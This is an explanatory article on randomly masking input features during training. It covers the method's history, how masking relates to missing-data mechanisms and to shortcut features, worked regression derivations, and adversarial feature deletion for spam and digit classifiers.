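# Randomly Masking Input Features During Training: What It Does for Invariance and for Missing Data

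## What input masking is and the two things it is meant to achieve

Input masking means hiding a random selection of a machine-learning model's input features each time the model trains on an example. Features are the separate pieces of information in the input, and the model has to learn to predict a target, such as whether a patient will return to hospital, from the ones that aren't hidden. Researchers also call the technique input dropout or blankout. It takes a few lines of code and works with almost any kind of model.

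People who use input masking hope that the model will keep working when some of its inputs are missing, or, more ambitiously, that it will stop relying on clues that happen to work in the training data and use signals that still hold in a new hospital or country. Some hope for both.

Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$, one per feature. The program draws a mask $m$, a list of $d$ zeros and ones in which each entry is 0 with probability $\delta$ (the mask rate) and 1 otherwise. The model then trains on $\tilde{x} = m \odot x$, where $\odot$ means multiplying position by position, so features with a mask entry of 0 become 0 and the rest stay unchanged. The program draws a new mask on every pass through the data, so the model sees the same example many times with different features masked. The target does not change. At test time, the model normally receives the unmasked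 input.

Here is one invented patient, with a mask rate of 0.25:

| | Age | Blood pressure | Glucose | Heart rate | Returned to hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 60 | 150 | 6 | 90 | yes |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Masked row | 60 | 0 | 6 | 90 | yes |
| Masked and rescaled | 80 | 0 | 8 | 120 | yes |

### The choices behind a mask

The designer first decides what counts as one hideable unit. In a table, it is usually a single column. In a photograph, a single pixel makes a poor unit because its neighbours carry nearly the same information, so many methods hide a whole patch. With sensors, the unit can be a channel, and with mixed data it can be an entire modality (one type of data, such as the image or the text). *MIST* (2026), a system that predicts patients' survival from genomic measurements and images of tissue slides, hides individual genomic features and, with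 probability 0.3, also hides the entire slide image.

The mask rate can be fixed or varied. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) often got the best results from neural networks by hiding about 20% of the inputs. *SHIFT* (2026), another survival model for genomic data, draws a new number of features to hide for each patient on each pass, from none to half of them. With 100 features, that number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, whereas hiding each feature independently with probability 0.25 would nearly always hide between 12 and 38. *SHIFT* therefore trains on both nearly complete records and records missing about half their features.

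The hidden value has to be replaced with something, usually zero. This can produce impossible inputs, such as the blood pressure of zero in the table. If the designer first shifts every feature so that its average is zero, the fill represents an average patient, which is at least possible. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reviews methods that explain a model's prediction by removing features. It catalogues the alternatives, including default values, blurring (for images) and values sampled from other data.

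Filling masked features with zeros also shrinks the input on average, so a model that adds up weighted features gets sums in training that average only $1-\delta$ times those from complete inputs. Dividing the surviving features by $1-\delta$ corrects this. In the last row of the table, an age of 60 is entered as 80 three times out of four and as 0 one time in four, so the average is still 60. Srivastava and colleagues made the equivalent correction at test time by shrinking the trained weights. Whether to correct at all depends on what the masking is for. When the test data will be complete, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, require the average prediction on masked inputs to equal the prediction on the full input. If the test data will have the same gaps as the training data, no correction is needed because the training and test inputs already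 match.

Last, the designer may supply a mask indicator, an extra input that marks which features are hidden. Without one, a model cannot distinguish a filled-in zero from a measured zero. Both *MIST* and *SHIFT* supply this information, but it may not be available in deployment. Globerson and Roweis noted in *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006) that a deleted feature may be known to be unavailable, but may also take on random values or a constant value.

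### Origins and close relatives

Wolf and Martin described an early version of input masking, which they called "feature knock-out", in *Regularization Through Feature Knock Out* (2004) and in a 2005 conference paper, *Robust Boosting for Learning from Few Examples*. They copied a training example, replaced the value of one feature with its value from another randomly chosen example, and kept the original label. They used this with boosting, which builds a classifier by adding simple rules one at a time, each based on a single feature. Whenever the algorithm picked a feature, they added a new example with that feature knocked out, which made similar but unused features more likely to be picked in the next round. Wolf and Martin wanted redundancy, which they compared to the way a good teacher repeats explanations so that students who miss one can still follow.

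Wolf and Martin found that knock-out produced redundancy. On ten public datasets, with only a tenth of each used for training, boosting with knock-out always used more features than boosting without it and had a lower average error on nine. On a dermatology dataset, the number of features rose from 3.8 to 18.9 and the error fell from 3.6% to 1.7%. The exception was an image segmentation dataset, where the number of features rose from 4.8 to 14.0 and the error from 6.7% to 7.8%. Many of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Wolf and Martin also proved that, for linear regression, knock-out amounts to a penalty on large weights.

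In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) set a fixed share of each input to zero and trained a network solely to reconstruct the original, which required no labels. They then used that network as the starting point for an ordinary classifier, which they trained on unmasked data. This is a form of masked pretraining, as is training a language model to fill in missing words. Vincent and colleagues already hoped that filling in blanks would force the network to capture "implicit invariances in the data". But input masking is defined by training a model to predict labels from partial inputs, and their classifier was not trained that way.

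Some methods sit in between. In *Reconstructing Randomly Masked Spectra Helps DNNs Identify Discriminant Wavenumbers* (2026), one network reconstructs hidden stretches of a spectrum, and a classifier trains on the reconstructed versions as extra data. Masking less than 10% of the spectrum made little difference, masking more than 80% did harm, and the best scheme masked between 30% and 70%. This is well above the 20% that Srivastava and colleagues favoured, perhaps because the classifier receives plausible guesses instead of blanks.

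Dropout is probably the best-known technique related to input masking. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) switched off each hidden unit of a neural network with probability 0.5 on every training example, to stop the units from depending on one another. Hidden units are the intermediate quantities that a network computes between its input and its output. Switching one off does not hide a feature, because each unit typically draws on many inputs. Blood pressure, for example, still affects the output through the remaining units, and the network can still base its output entirely on it.

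Hinton and colleagues masked inputs as well as hidden units. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain network was 160 errors on the 10,000 test images. Dropping hidden units reduced that to about 130, and dropping a random 20% of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110. The test digits were complete and came from the same source as the training digits, so the improvement shows less overfitting (learning patterns that hold only in the training sample) and isn't evidence for either of the two benefits above.

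The distinction matters because, for a long time, reducing overfitting was the more common reason to mask inputs. When van der Maaten and colleagues gave blankout a general mathematical treatment in 2014, they listed two reasons to use it: better generalisation to data from the same source, and protection against features that go missing at test time. They did not list better generalisation to data from a different source.

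### Three kinds of missing data

How well masking prepares a model for real missing values depends on why they are missing. Statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin in 1976. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) states this scheme in terms of the probability of a pattern of missing values $m$, given the features $x$ and the target $y$.

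Data are missing completely at random when the pattern of missing values does not depend on the data, $p(m \mid x, y) = p(m)$. *MissHDD* (2025), a paper on filling in incomplete tables, gives the example of a blood sample misplaced in transport. "Missing at random" is a confusing name for the case where the pattern may depend on observed values but not on the missing ones. *Label-Guided Imputation via Forest-Based Proximities for Improved Time Series Classification* (2025) suggests that a wearable device might lose the heart rate more often during rest, while the motion sensor still records that the wearer is resting. Data are missing not at random when the pattern depends on the missing values themselves. *MissHDD* gives the example of patients with very high glucose, who tend not to return for the follow-up visit where it would be measured.

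Values hidden by a random training mask are always missing completely at random, because the program draws the mask without looking at the data. *Marformer* (2026), which presents a model for predicting missing values, notes that features can meet this definition even if they go missing at different rates or go missing together. An engineer can therefore design masks to imitate a machine failure that wipes out three measurements at once.

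Such a mask cannot imitate the gap left by a patient who stays away because of high glucose, since that gap is evidence about the patient and a gap created by masking is not. Masking may even make informative gaps already in the training data less useful. *MIST* and *SHIFT* mark artificial and natural gaps in the same way, so the model cannot distinguish them.

### Stable features and shortcuts

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment to illustrate the problem that invariance, the more ambitious benefit, is meant to solve. A network is trained to distinguish photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. The network learns to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it misclassifies a cow on a beach.

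An environment is a setting that produces data, such as a country, a hospital or a scanner. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country in which 80% of cows stand on green and another in which 90% do. Suppose each country has as many camels as cows, and that 20% of camels in the first and 10% in the second stand on green. An animal on green is then a cow 80% of the time in the first country and 90% of the time in the second. In a third country, where 30% of cows and 70% of camels stand on green, it is a cow only 30% of the time, so a network that relies on the background would do worse there than random guessing.

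Unlike the background, a cow's outline indicates a cow in all three environments. The outline is a stable feature, which means its relation to the target is the same in every environment. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, write this as $Y \perp E \mid X_s$, meaning that once the stable feature $X_s$ is known, the environment $E$ adds no information about the target $Y$. The background fails this condition. It is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the target in the training data but whose relation to the target changes elsewhere.

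Ordinary testing does not expose shortcuts, because test photographs from the same countries show the same pastures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case in which a network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly in X-rays from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

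### Two claims, and why one does not imply the other

The first claim is that masking makes a model robust to missing inputs. Because the model was trained on incomplete examples, it should handle them well, at least if the real gaps resemble those in training.

The second claim is that masking moves a model toward stable features. Diaz and colleagues make this claim explicitly for medical scans. They feed a network both the raw image and features chosen because they barely change between scanners, and they prove, under stated assumptions, that a network trained with random masking must use the stable features. The proof doesn't show that the network stops using the shortcut, though, and their setup requires someone to have identified the stable features beforehand.

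How often a feature is available does not show whether it is stable. The metal token could be on every X-ray a hospital takes and still be a shortcut, while an expensive laboratory test can be stable but missing for most patients. Random masking does not distinguish stable features from shortcuts. If each cow photograph is reduced to two features, background and shape, and each is masked independently at a rate of 0.2, the model sees both in 64% of cases, shape alone in 16%, background alone in 16%, and neither in 4%. It therefore gets as much practice at recognising cows from grass alone as from shape alone. *Representation Curriculum* (2026), a paper on ranking systems that rely too heavily on an item's past popularity, calls random masking "semantics-oblivious" for this reason, and proposes training on the item's content first and adding the popularity signals later.

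Methods designed to find stable features use information that random masking does not. Invariant Risk Minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, penalises a model whose best prediction rule differs between environments, whereas random masking does not compare environments at all. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that Invariant Risk Minimization works only if the shortcut varies in strength across the training environments.

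Masking could still help indirectly. When a model can predict well from one very strong shortcut, training does little to make it learn other features. Hiding the shortcut part of the time makes those features more useful for reducing the training loss. If some of the features it then learns are stable, they can outweigh the shortcut when the shortcut fails. Whether this works depends largely on how the shortcut is spread across the input. A token in one corner of an X-ray is easy to cover. When grass fills most of a photograph, a patch that covers a tenth of the picture will leave plenty of grass showing and may well hide the cow's head.

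The two claims also call for different experiments. To test the first, a researcher deletes features from in-domain data (data from the environments the model trained on) and measures how far accuracy falls. To test the second, the researcher gives the model complete out-of-domain inputs, which come from an environment it has never seen. A classifier that can recognise pasture from any remaining part of a photograph would do very well in the first experiment and badly in the second.

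## Linear models: masking spreads weight across features

For linear regression, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect of input masking, so we can check both claims on paper. Masking protects a linear model against losing its best feature, but makes its predictions somewhat less accurate if it loses a weaker one. Masking also reduces the model's reliance on a shortcut if the shortcut is the stronger predictor, but increases that reliance if the shortcut is the weaker predictor.

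A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its prediction for example $i$ is $\sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}$, where $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\beta_j$ is its weight. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors on the training data.

### The penalty that masking adds

Masking with rescaling multiplies each $x_{ij}$ by a random number $\xi_{ij}$, which is 0 with probability $\delta$ and $1/(1-\delta)$ otherwise. The average of $\xi_{ij}$ is 1, and its variance is

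$$(1-\delta)\cdot\frac{1}{(1-\delta)^2} - 1 = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

That comes to 0.25 at a mask rate of 0.2, 1 at a rate of 0.5, and 9 at a rate of 0.9.

The prediction for a masked example is $\sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\xi_{ij}$. Averaged over all possible masks, it equals the prediction for the complete example. Because the mask entries are independent, the variance of the prediction is the sum of the variances of its terms, $\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j \beta_j^2 x_{ij}^2$.

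The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance. Applying this to the error on example $i$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y_i - \textstyle\sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\xi_{ij}\big)^2\Big] = \big(y_i - \textstyle\sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\big)^2 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j \beta_j^2 x_{ij}^2 .$$

Summing over the training examples gives the quantity that masked training minimises:

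$$\sum_i \big(y_i - \textstyle\sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\big)^2 \;+\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j \beta_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2 .$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary squared error on complete data, and the right-hand term penalises large weights. The expression no longer contains the masks, so an analyst could minimise it directly without drawing any at random. Van der Maaten and colleagues use the same idea in their method, marginalised corrupted features.

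Because the penalty squares each weight, it is smaller when weight is spread across features than when it is concentrated. If two features are identical and the model needs a total weight of 1, putting it all on one feature gives a penalty of $1^2 = 1$, up to a constant factor, while splitting it equally gives $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Splitting the weight leaves predictions on complete data unchanged and provides the redundancy that Wolf and Martin wanted.

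Setting the derivative to zero gives the weights themselves. With unlimited data they are

$$\beta = \Big(\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\mathrm{diag}\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\Big)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[xy].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ is a table of the average product of every pair of features, "diag" keeps only the diagonal (each feature's average square), and $\mathbb{E}[xy]$ lists the average product of each feature with the target. Masking enlarges only the diagonal. Ordinary regression would give the same weights if independent noise were added to each feature in proportion to that feature's size.

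Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020) derive this formula in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* while proving a theorem about defending a model against a worst-case opponent. They note that the masked weights generally differ from the best linear predictor's, even with unlimited data. Collecting more examples at the same mask rate therefore does not undo the effect.

They also compare the formula with ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, $\sum_j \beta_j^2$. Under ridge regression, recording a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms changes the predictions, because the coefficient becomes a thousand times smaller and its penalty almost vanishes. Under masking, the change of units has no effect, because the penalty depends on the product $\beta_j x_{ij}$, which stays the same. If the analyst first rescales every column to the same average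 square, as is common, the two methods are equivalent.

### A worked example with two features

Let the target $y$ have mean 0 and variance 1. Feature A is $y$ plus noise of variance 0.25, and feature B is $y$ plus separate noise of variance 1, so A is the better predictor. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = \begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[xy] = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

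Without masking, the formula gives A a weight of 2/3 and B a weight of 1/6. A mask rate of 0.5 doubles the diagonal entries to 2.5 and 4, which halves A's weight to 1/3 and leaves B's at 1/6.

The smaller total weight pulls every prediction toward zero, which by itself raises the squared error on complete data from 0.17 to 0.31. Multiplying both masked weights by about 1.64, the factor that best fits the training data, separates this shrinkage from the change in relative reliance and gives weights of 0.545 and 0.273. The table compares the two models, with a missing feature set to zero.

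| Situation at test time | Squared error, no masking | Squared error, masking at 0.5, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Both features as in training | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| A missing | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| B missing | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| A reverses sign | 2.39 | 1.77 |
| B reverses sign | 0.39 | 0.68 |

In the two rows with missing features, masking cuts the error by 0.12 when A is missing and raises it by 0.06 when B is missing. If each is equally likely to be missing, the average error falls from 0.47 to 0.44, while the error on complete data rises by about 0.015. Masking protects only partially because the model uses the same two weights whichever features are present. A model fitted to B alone would have an error of 0.50 when A is missing, compared with 0.60 for the masked model.

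The last two rows, in which one feature reverses sign, bear on the second claim. The reversed feature still varies with the target but in the opposite direction, like the grass in the cow photographs once the animals have swapped habitats. If A is the shortcut, masking helps, although its error of 1.77 is still worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. If B is the shortcut, masking does harm because it has moved weight from A, the stable feature, to B.

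Masking can still be worthwhile when you don't know which feature is the shortcut. If A and B are equally likely to reverse, masking lowers the average squared error from 1.39 to 1.22, because it shrinks the largest failures, which dominate that average. An invariant model would do much better, with an error of 0.50 if A is the shortcut and 0.20 if B is, but building it requires knowing which feature to drop.

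Raising the mask rate does not solve the problem. The ratio of A's weight to B's is 4 without masking, 2.67 at a rate of 0.2, 2 at 0.5 and 1.65 at 0.9. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the diagonal dominates the rest of the table and the ratio tends to 1.6, which is the ratio of the weights A and B would get in separate one-feature regressions (0.8 and 0.5). At very high mask rates, a feature's relative weight therefore depends only on how well it predicts the target by itself in the training data, regardless of whether it is a stable feature or a shortcut.

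The formula also shows that the effect of masking depends on how a shortcut is spread across the input. Suppose B is the shortcut and the data contain ten identical copies of it, as when grass fills ten patches of a photograph. Ordinary regression gives the ten copies a combined weight of 1/6, as before. Masking penalizes a weight split equally among ten copies a tenth as much as the same weight on one copy. At a mask rate of 0.5, the copies' combined weight rises to 0.33 and A's falls to 0.27, so the weaker predictor now has more influence. After rescaling to fit the training data, the error when B reverses is 1.36, compared with 0.39 for a model trained without masking.

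Masking can do harm even when every feature is stable. Suppose a clinic records each patient's clothed weight and the weight of the clothes. Subtracting the second from the first gives body weight. Because clothes weight alone doesn't help predict body weight, masking shrinks its coefficient relative to that of clothed weight. If body weight and clothes weight are unrelated and both have variance 1 (in suitable units), masking at a rate of 0.5, again followed by rescaling, changes the coefficients from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and −0.4. The squared error rises from 0 to 0.2.

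### Logistic regression and rare features

Many tasks call for a category instead of a number. Logistic regression adds up weighted features in the same way and then converts the sum into a probability, $p_i$. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that masking adds a penalty to this model too, and that the penalty does not depend on the labels. The exact expression is hard to interpret, so they used an approximation:

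$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_i\sum_j p_i(1-p_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,\beta_j^2 .$$

The new factor is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures the uncertainty of the model's prediction for example $i$. It is 0.25 when the model gives even odds, 0.09 when it gives one class a probability of 90%, and about 0.01 when that probability is 99%. A large weight therefore adds little to the penalty on examples that the model classifies with high confidence, and nothing on examples where the feature is zero.

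That favours rare but decisive features. In a set of a thousand film reviews, for example, each feature might be 1 if a certain word appears and 0 if it does not. If "unwatchable" appears in ten reviews and the model is 95% sure of its answer each time, the sum for that word is $10 \times 0.0475 \approx 0.5$ times its squared weight. If "film" appears in all thousand and the model is on average close to even odds, the sum for that word is nearly 250 times its squared weight. Ridge regression would penalise equal weights on the two words equally.

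Part of that gap comes from how often each word appears, and rescaling the columns would remove that part. Wager and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which all columns had the same expected size. They created 50 useful features in five groups of ten, with each group active in only 4% of examples, and added 1,000 noise features. They trained each model on 75 examples. Where useful features were active, logistic regression with masking was right 73% of the time, compared with 66% for a ridge penalty. Accuracy over all examples was lower, at 55% and 53%, because four in five examples contained no signal.

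The gains on real text were smaller but fairly consistent. Training with the approximate masking penalty was more accurate than ridge-penalised logistic regression on all six document-classification datasets, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Since the penalty does not involve labels, Wager and colleagues could also estimate it from unlabelled documents. This improved accuracy further on five of the six datasets, but on a small set of film reviews it reduced accuracy from 81.23% to 80.33%, slightly below the ridge result. On a larger collection of IMDB film reviews, with single words and word pairs as features, the version with unlabelled data reached 91.98%, compared with 91.22% for the best earlier result in their comparison.

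Those scores are now of historical interest, and they came from test documents similar to the training documents. They show that the penalty suits text, where many informative words are rare, but not that it favours stable features. There is some reason to worry that it favours unstable ones. "Unwatchable" is rare and strongly predictive, but so is the name of a director whose films all happened to get bad reviews in the training data, and the penalty is equally light on both. It could also be light on the metal token on the X-rays if the token appeared on only a few scans and nearly always with pneumonia.

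Wager and colleagues note, however, that a rare feature escapes the penalty only if the model makes confident predictions whenever that feature is active, which usually requires other features that support the same prediction. This is in some tension with dropout's original purpose of discouraging such dependence between features.

On a task of sorting newsgroup posts, Wager and colleagues found the approximation accurate for most of training, but less so as the model became very confident. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, found that the exact penalty can behave quite differently from a ridge penalty. When a model puts all its weight on one feature, the penalty stays below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) however large that weight becomes, but it usually grows without limit when the model puts weight on two features and both weights grow together.

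When the only feature in a one-feature model is hidden, the model falls back to even odds, for a loss of $\ln 2$. In a model with two features that sometimes disagree, hiding one can turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one, and the loss for that keeps growing with the weights. This doesn't happen when the two features never disagree, because either can replace the other.

In the two-feature example, masking always shifts relative weight from A toward B under squared loss, but in classification with logistic loss it can favour a single heavily weighted feature when the available features conflict. Helmbold and Long constructed some data distributions on which masking is far more accurate than ridge regression and others on which it is far less accurate.

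### When there are more features than examples

The examples so far assumed plenty of data. But a study of gene activity may have thousands of features and only a few hundred patients. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the training method determines which set the model learns.

A single training example with features 1 and 3 and target 10 shows how masking affects the choice of weights. By the usual convention, ordinary least squares takes the solution with the smallest weights, 1 and 3, so the first feature contributes 1 to the prediction and the second contributes 9. Masking instead penalises the squared contributions, so it favours weights of 5 and 1.67, with each feature contributing 5. This preference holds at any mask rate above zero. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) derives the general result,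 and in its simulations even very weak masking gave a different error from no masking.

Lin and colleagues describe the effect in terms of the data's spectrum, which records how much the data vary in each independent direction. If the features are uncorrelated, the spectrum is the list of their variances. Masking penalises each feature in proportion to its variance, which is equivalent to rescaling all the features to the same variance and then applying a ridge penalty. The rescaling flattens the spectrum and removes the advantage that high-variance features would otherwise have.

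Whether flattening the spectrum helps depends on where the useful information is. In many datasets, a few directions vary a great deal and carry most of the signal, while the rest are mostly noise. An ordinary fit benefits from this structure, and flattening the spectrum removes that benefit. In simulations with features of equal variance, masking performed about as well as adding well-tuned Gaussian noise, which amounts to ridge regression. When the variances fell off steeply, Gaussian noise did better. However, masking was less sensitive to its setting, which is an advantage in practice.

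The analysis splits the error into two parts. Variance is the error that comes from fitting noise in a particular training sample, and bias is the error that comes from systematically missing part of the signal. Masking reduces variance and increases bias. Writing $n$ for the number of examples, $p$ for the number of features and $\psi$ for $\delta/(1-\delta)$, Lin and colleagues bound the share of the signal lost to bias, up to a constant factor, by

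$$\frac{(\psi n + p)^2}{n^2 + (\psi n + p)^2}.$$

At a mask rate of 0.2, the bound is 0.11 with 1,000 examples and 100 features. With 100 examples and 1,000 features it is 0.99, which allows the model to lose nearly all of the signal. Masking still reduced the overall error in simulations with only twice as many features as examples, but it is risky for regression when there are far more features than examples.

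Shrinking the signal hurts classification less than regression because a classifier needs only the correct sign. Suppose a single feature carries the signal, and masking shrinks its contribution to a tenth of the correct size, while the noise features together contribute a fiftieth. This model misses 81% of the signal's variance in regression, but it gets the sign wrong only about 6% of the time on normally distributed data, because the remaining signal is five times as large as the noise. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, masking improved classification at every mask rate they tried.

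Lin and colleagues also considered masking some features more often than others. Masking the informative features less than the noise features reduces bias, and it reduced the error in a simulation with 128 features, only one of them informative. If the informative features are masked more than the rest, the guarantee becomes no better than the error from always predicting zero. A designer who knows which features are informative can therefore do better than uniform masking. But "informative" means informative in the training distribution, and the test data came from that same distribution. A strong shortcut would also count as informative, so this scheme would mask it less often than the noise features.

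### From linear models to neural networks

The exact algebra no longer holds once a network has hidden layers. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) covers dropout more broadly, including the dropping of hidden units. It proves that the resulting penalty can depend on the labels and can be negative, in which case dropout favours a set of weights instead of discouraging it. Neither is possible in the models that Wager and colleagues studied.

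A recent experiment suggests that the difference matters in practice. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) estimated the ridge penalty that best matched the effect of dropout in a network, then retrained the network from the same starting weights with that penalty in place of dropout. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.85% with the ridge penalty and 97.86% with neither, so the penalty recovered none of the gain from dropout. More elaborate penalties may do better. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) starts from the penalty for a single linear layer and adds terms that depend on attention, the mechanism by which transformer networks combine different parts of their input.

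*Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest counterpart to the linear result for masking at the input. Its Gaussian masking multiplies every feature by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\kappa$, which distorts features without removing them completely. In a linear model with squared loss, only the mean and variance of the multiplier matter, so Gaussian masking has exactly the same effect as ordinary masking at rate $\delta$, where $\kappa^2 = \delta/(1-\delta)$. A $\kappa$ of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a mask rate of about 4%, and a $\kappa$ of 1 to 50%.

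Their network has one layer of hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its weighted input is negative. Kolomyaki and colleagues prove that the average loss under masking is approximately the loss of a slightly smoothed version of the network plus a penalty. If $f$ is the network's output, the penalty is roughly

$$\frac{\kappa^2}{2}\sum_i\sum_j\Big(x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\Big)^2 .$$

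The derivative measures how strongly the output responds to feature $j$ on example $i$. In a linear model, it equals $\beta_j$, and the expression reduces to the penalty derived at the start of this section, apart from a factor of ½ that comes from halving the squared error. The penalty therefore also favors spreading the two-layer network's reliance over many features, but now separately for each example. It does not depend on stability across environments either.

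Kolomyaki and colleagues also prove that the expected loss on unmasked training data shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step until it reaches a floor, which is lower when the masking noise is weaker. The proof assumes weak noise and an extremely wide network, in which the number of hidden units grows at least as the fourth power of the number of examples. Their simulation showed the same pattern with 500 examples and only 100 hidden units, so the result may hold beyond the theorem's assumptions.

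They then trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and tested them on clean images from the same collection. A network with one hidden layer became slightly more accurate at a $\kappa$ of about 0.2, then steadily less accurate, falling to 49.9% at 1.8. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, kept its accuracy of about 71% at 0.2 and declined after that. Stronger masking reduced how much a network memorised about individual images, but also made it considerably less accurate. An attack designed to work out which images a network had trained on scored 0.78 against a network trained without masking and 0.54 against one trained with a $\kappa$ of 1.8, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

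## Spam filters and dead pixels: random against worst-case deletion

Random masking hides features regardless of how useful they are, but spammers stop using the specific words that a filter has learned to treat as signs of spam. Globerson and Roweis therefore trained classifiers against an adversary that deletes the most useful features of each example. In later experiments, random masking protected better than adversarial training when the real deletions were random, and Blanchet and colleagues proved that random masking is the worst case within a certain family of noise. Both approaches prepare a model for features that disappear or become noisy, but not for a shortcut whose relation to the target changes.

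### The deletion game

*Nightmare at Test Time* considers features that are useful when a classifier is trained but later disappear. The word "hurricane" may identify spam in the training emails and never appear again, and a few pixels may die in a face-recognition system's camera. Globerson and Roweis considered training for random deletion, but objected that this "may not be a correct model of the deletion statistics". They instead assumed only that at most $K$ features disappear from any one example.

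Their classifier is linear. Let $y$ be the correct answer, +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate email, and let $c_j = y\,w_j x_j$ be the support that feature $j$ gives to that answer. The classifier is right when these contributions add up to more than zero. The hinge loss, a standard training loss, also demands a safety margin of 1:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_j c_j\Big).$$

The adversary knows the weights and the correct answer, and sets $K$ features of each example to zero. To do the most damage, it removes the $K$ largest contributions. If $s$ is their sum, the worst-case hinge loss is

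$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_j c_j + s\Big).$$

Suppose four words in an email contribute 1.2, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. The total is 1.8, so the loss is zero. An adversary with $K=1$ deletes the first word, which leaves 0.6. The classifier is still right, but the loss is now 0.4. With $K=2$ the total falls to 0.1 and the loss rises to 0.9.

The adversary's choice is easy to compute because the contributions are additive. There are more than $10^{79}$ ways to delete 50 pixels from a 784-pixel image, but sorting the pixels by contribution quickly finds the worst set.

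Training is harder, because the worst deletion changes whenever the weights change. Globerson and Roweis got around this by rewriting $s$ as a minimum. Pick any threshold $z$, multiply it by $K$, and add the amount by which each contribution exceeds it:

$$Kz+\sum_j \max(0,\,c_j-z).$$

The result is never less than $s$, and it equals $s$ when $z$ is the $K$-th largest contribution. In the email with $K=1$, a threshold of $z = 1.2$ gives 1.2, 0.3 gives 1.4, and 2 gives 2. The training program can therefore minimise over the thresholds and the weights together.

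The remaining problem has squared weights in its objective and only linear constraints, so it is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Globerson and Roweis called it FDROP. It needs roughly one variable for every feature of every training example, so they considered it practical for about a thousand examples with a thousand features.

They also considered a milder adversary that has to delete the same $K$ features from every example, which is closer to a pixel failing permanently. But they found no efficient way to train against it other than trying every possible set of $K$ features.

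### Tests on digits and email

Globerson and Roweis compared FDROP with an ordinary support vector machine, which uses the same hinge loss and penalty on large weights but has no adversary. Their first test used artificial data with 20 features. The labeling rule gave the first feature a weight of 5 and each of the others −2. They varied the probability of deleting the first feature at test time from 0 to 1. The ordinary classifier's error rose with that probability, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant. All errors were between about 20% and 30%. This test was easy for FDROP, since $K$ was 1 and only one feature was ever deleted.

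The second test used 12 pairs of MNIST digits that are hard to tell apart, such as 4 and 9, with only 50 training images of each digit. Each test image had between 0 and 150 pixels deleted. Error rates ranged from about 10% to 40%, and FDROP's rose more slowly than the ordinary classifier's as more pixels were deleted.

These test deletions were random, even though FDROP trains for the worst case. FDROP did well on them, but only after Globerson and Roweis tuned $K$ on separate images with the same number of randomly deleted pixels. The best $K$ averaged between about 10 and 20, far below the maximum of 150 deleted pixels. Random deletion does much less harm per pixel than worst-case deletion, partly because most of an MNIST image is black background, where pixels are already zero.

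For the spam test, they trained on just 50 emails at a time. On SpamBase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, FDROP beat the ordinary classifier even when they deleted no features. They suggested that either the emails changed over time or the ordinary classifier overfitted. Overfitting seems likely with so few training emails. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, described by 185 terms, FDROP was ahead until about 20 terms were missing. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than calling every email legitimate, which is wrong 40% of the time. No spammer reacted to the filter in either test, so the tests provide little evidence of how FDROP would perform against spammers who adapt, which is the problem that motivated it.

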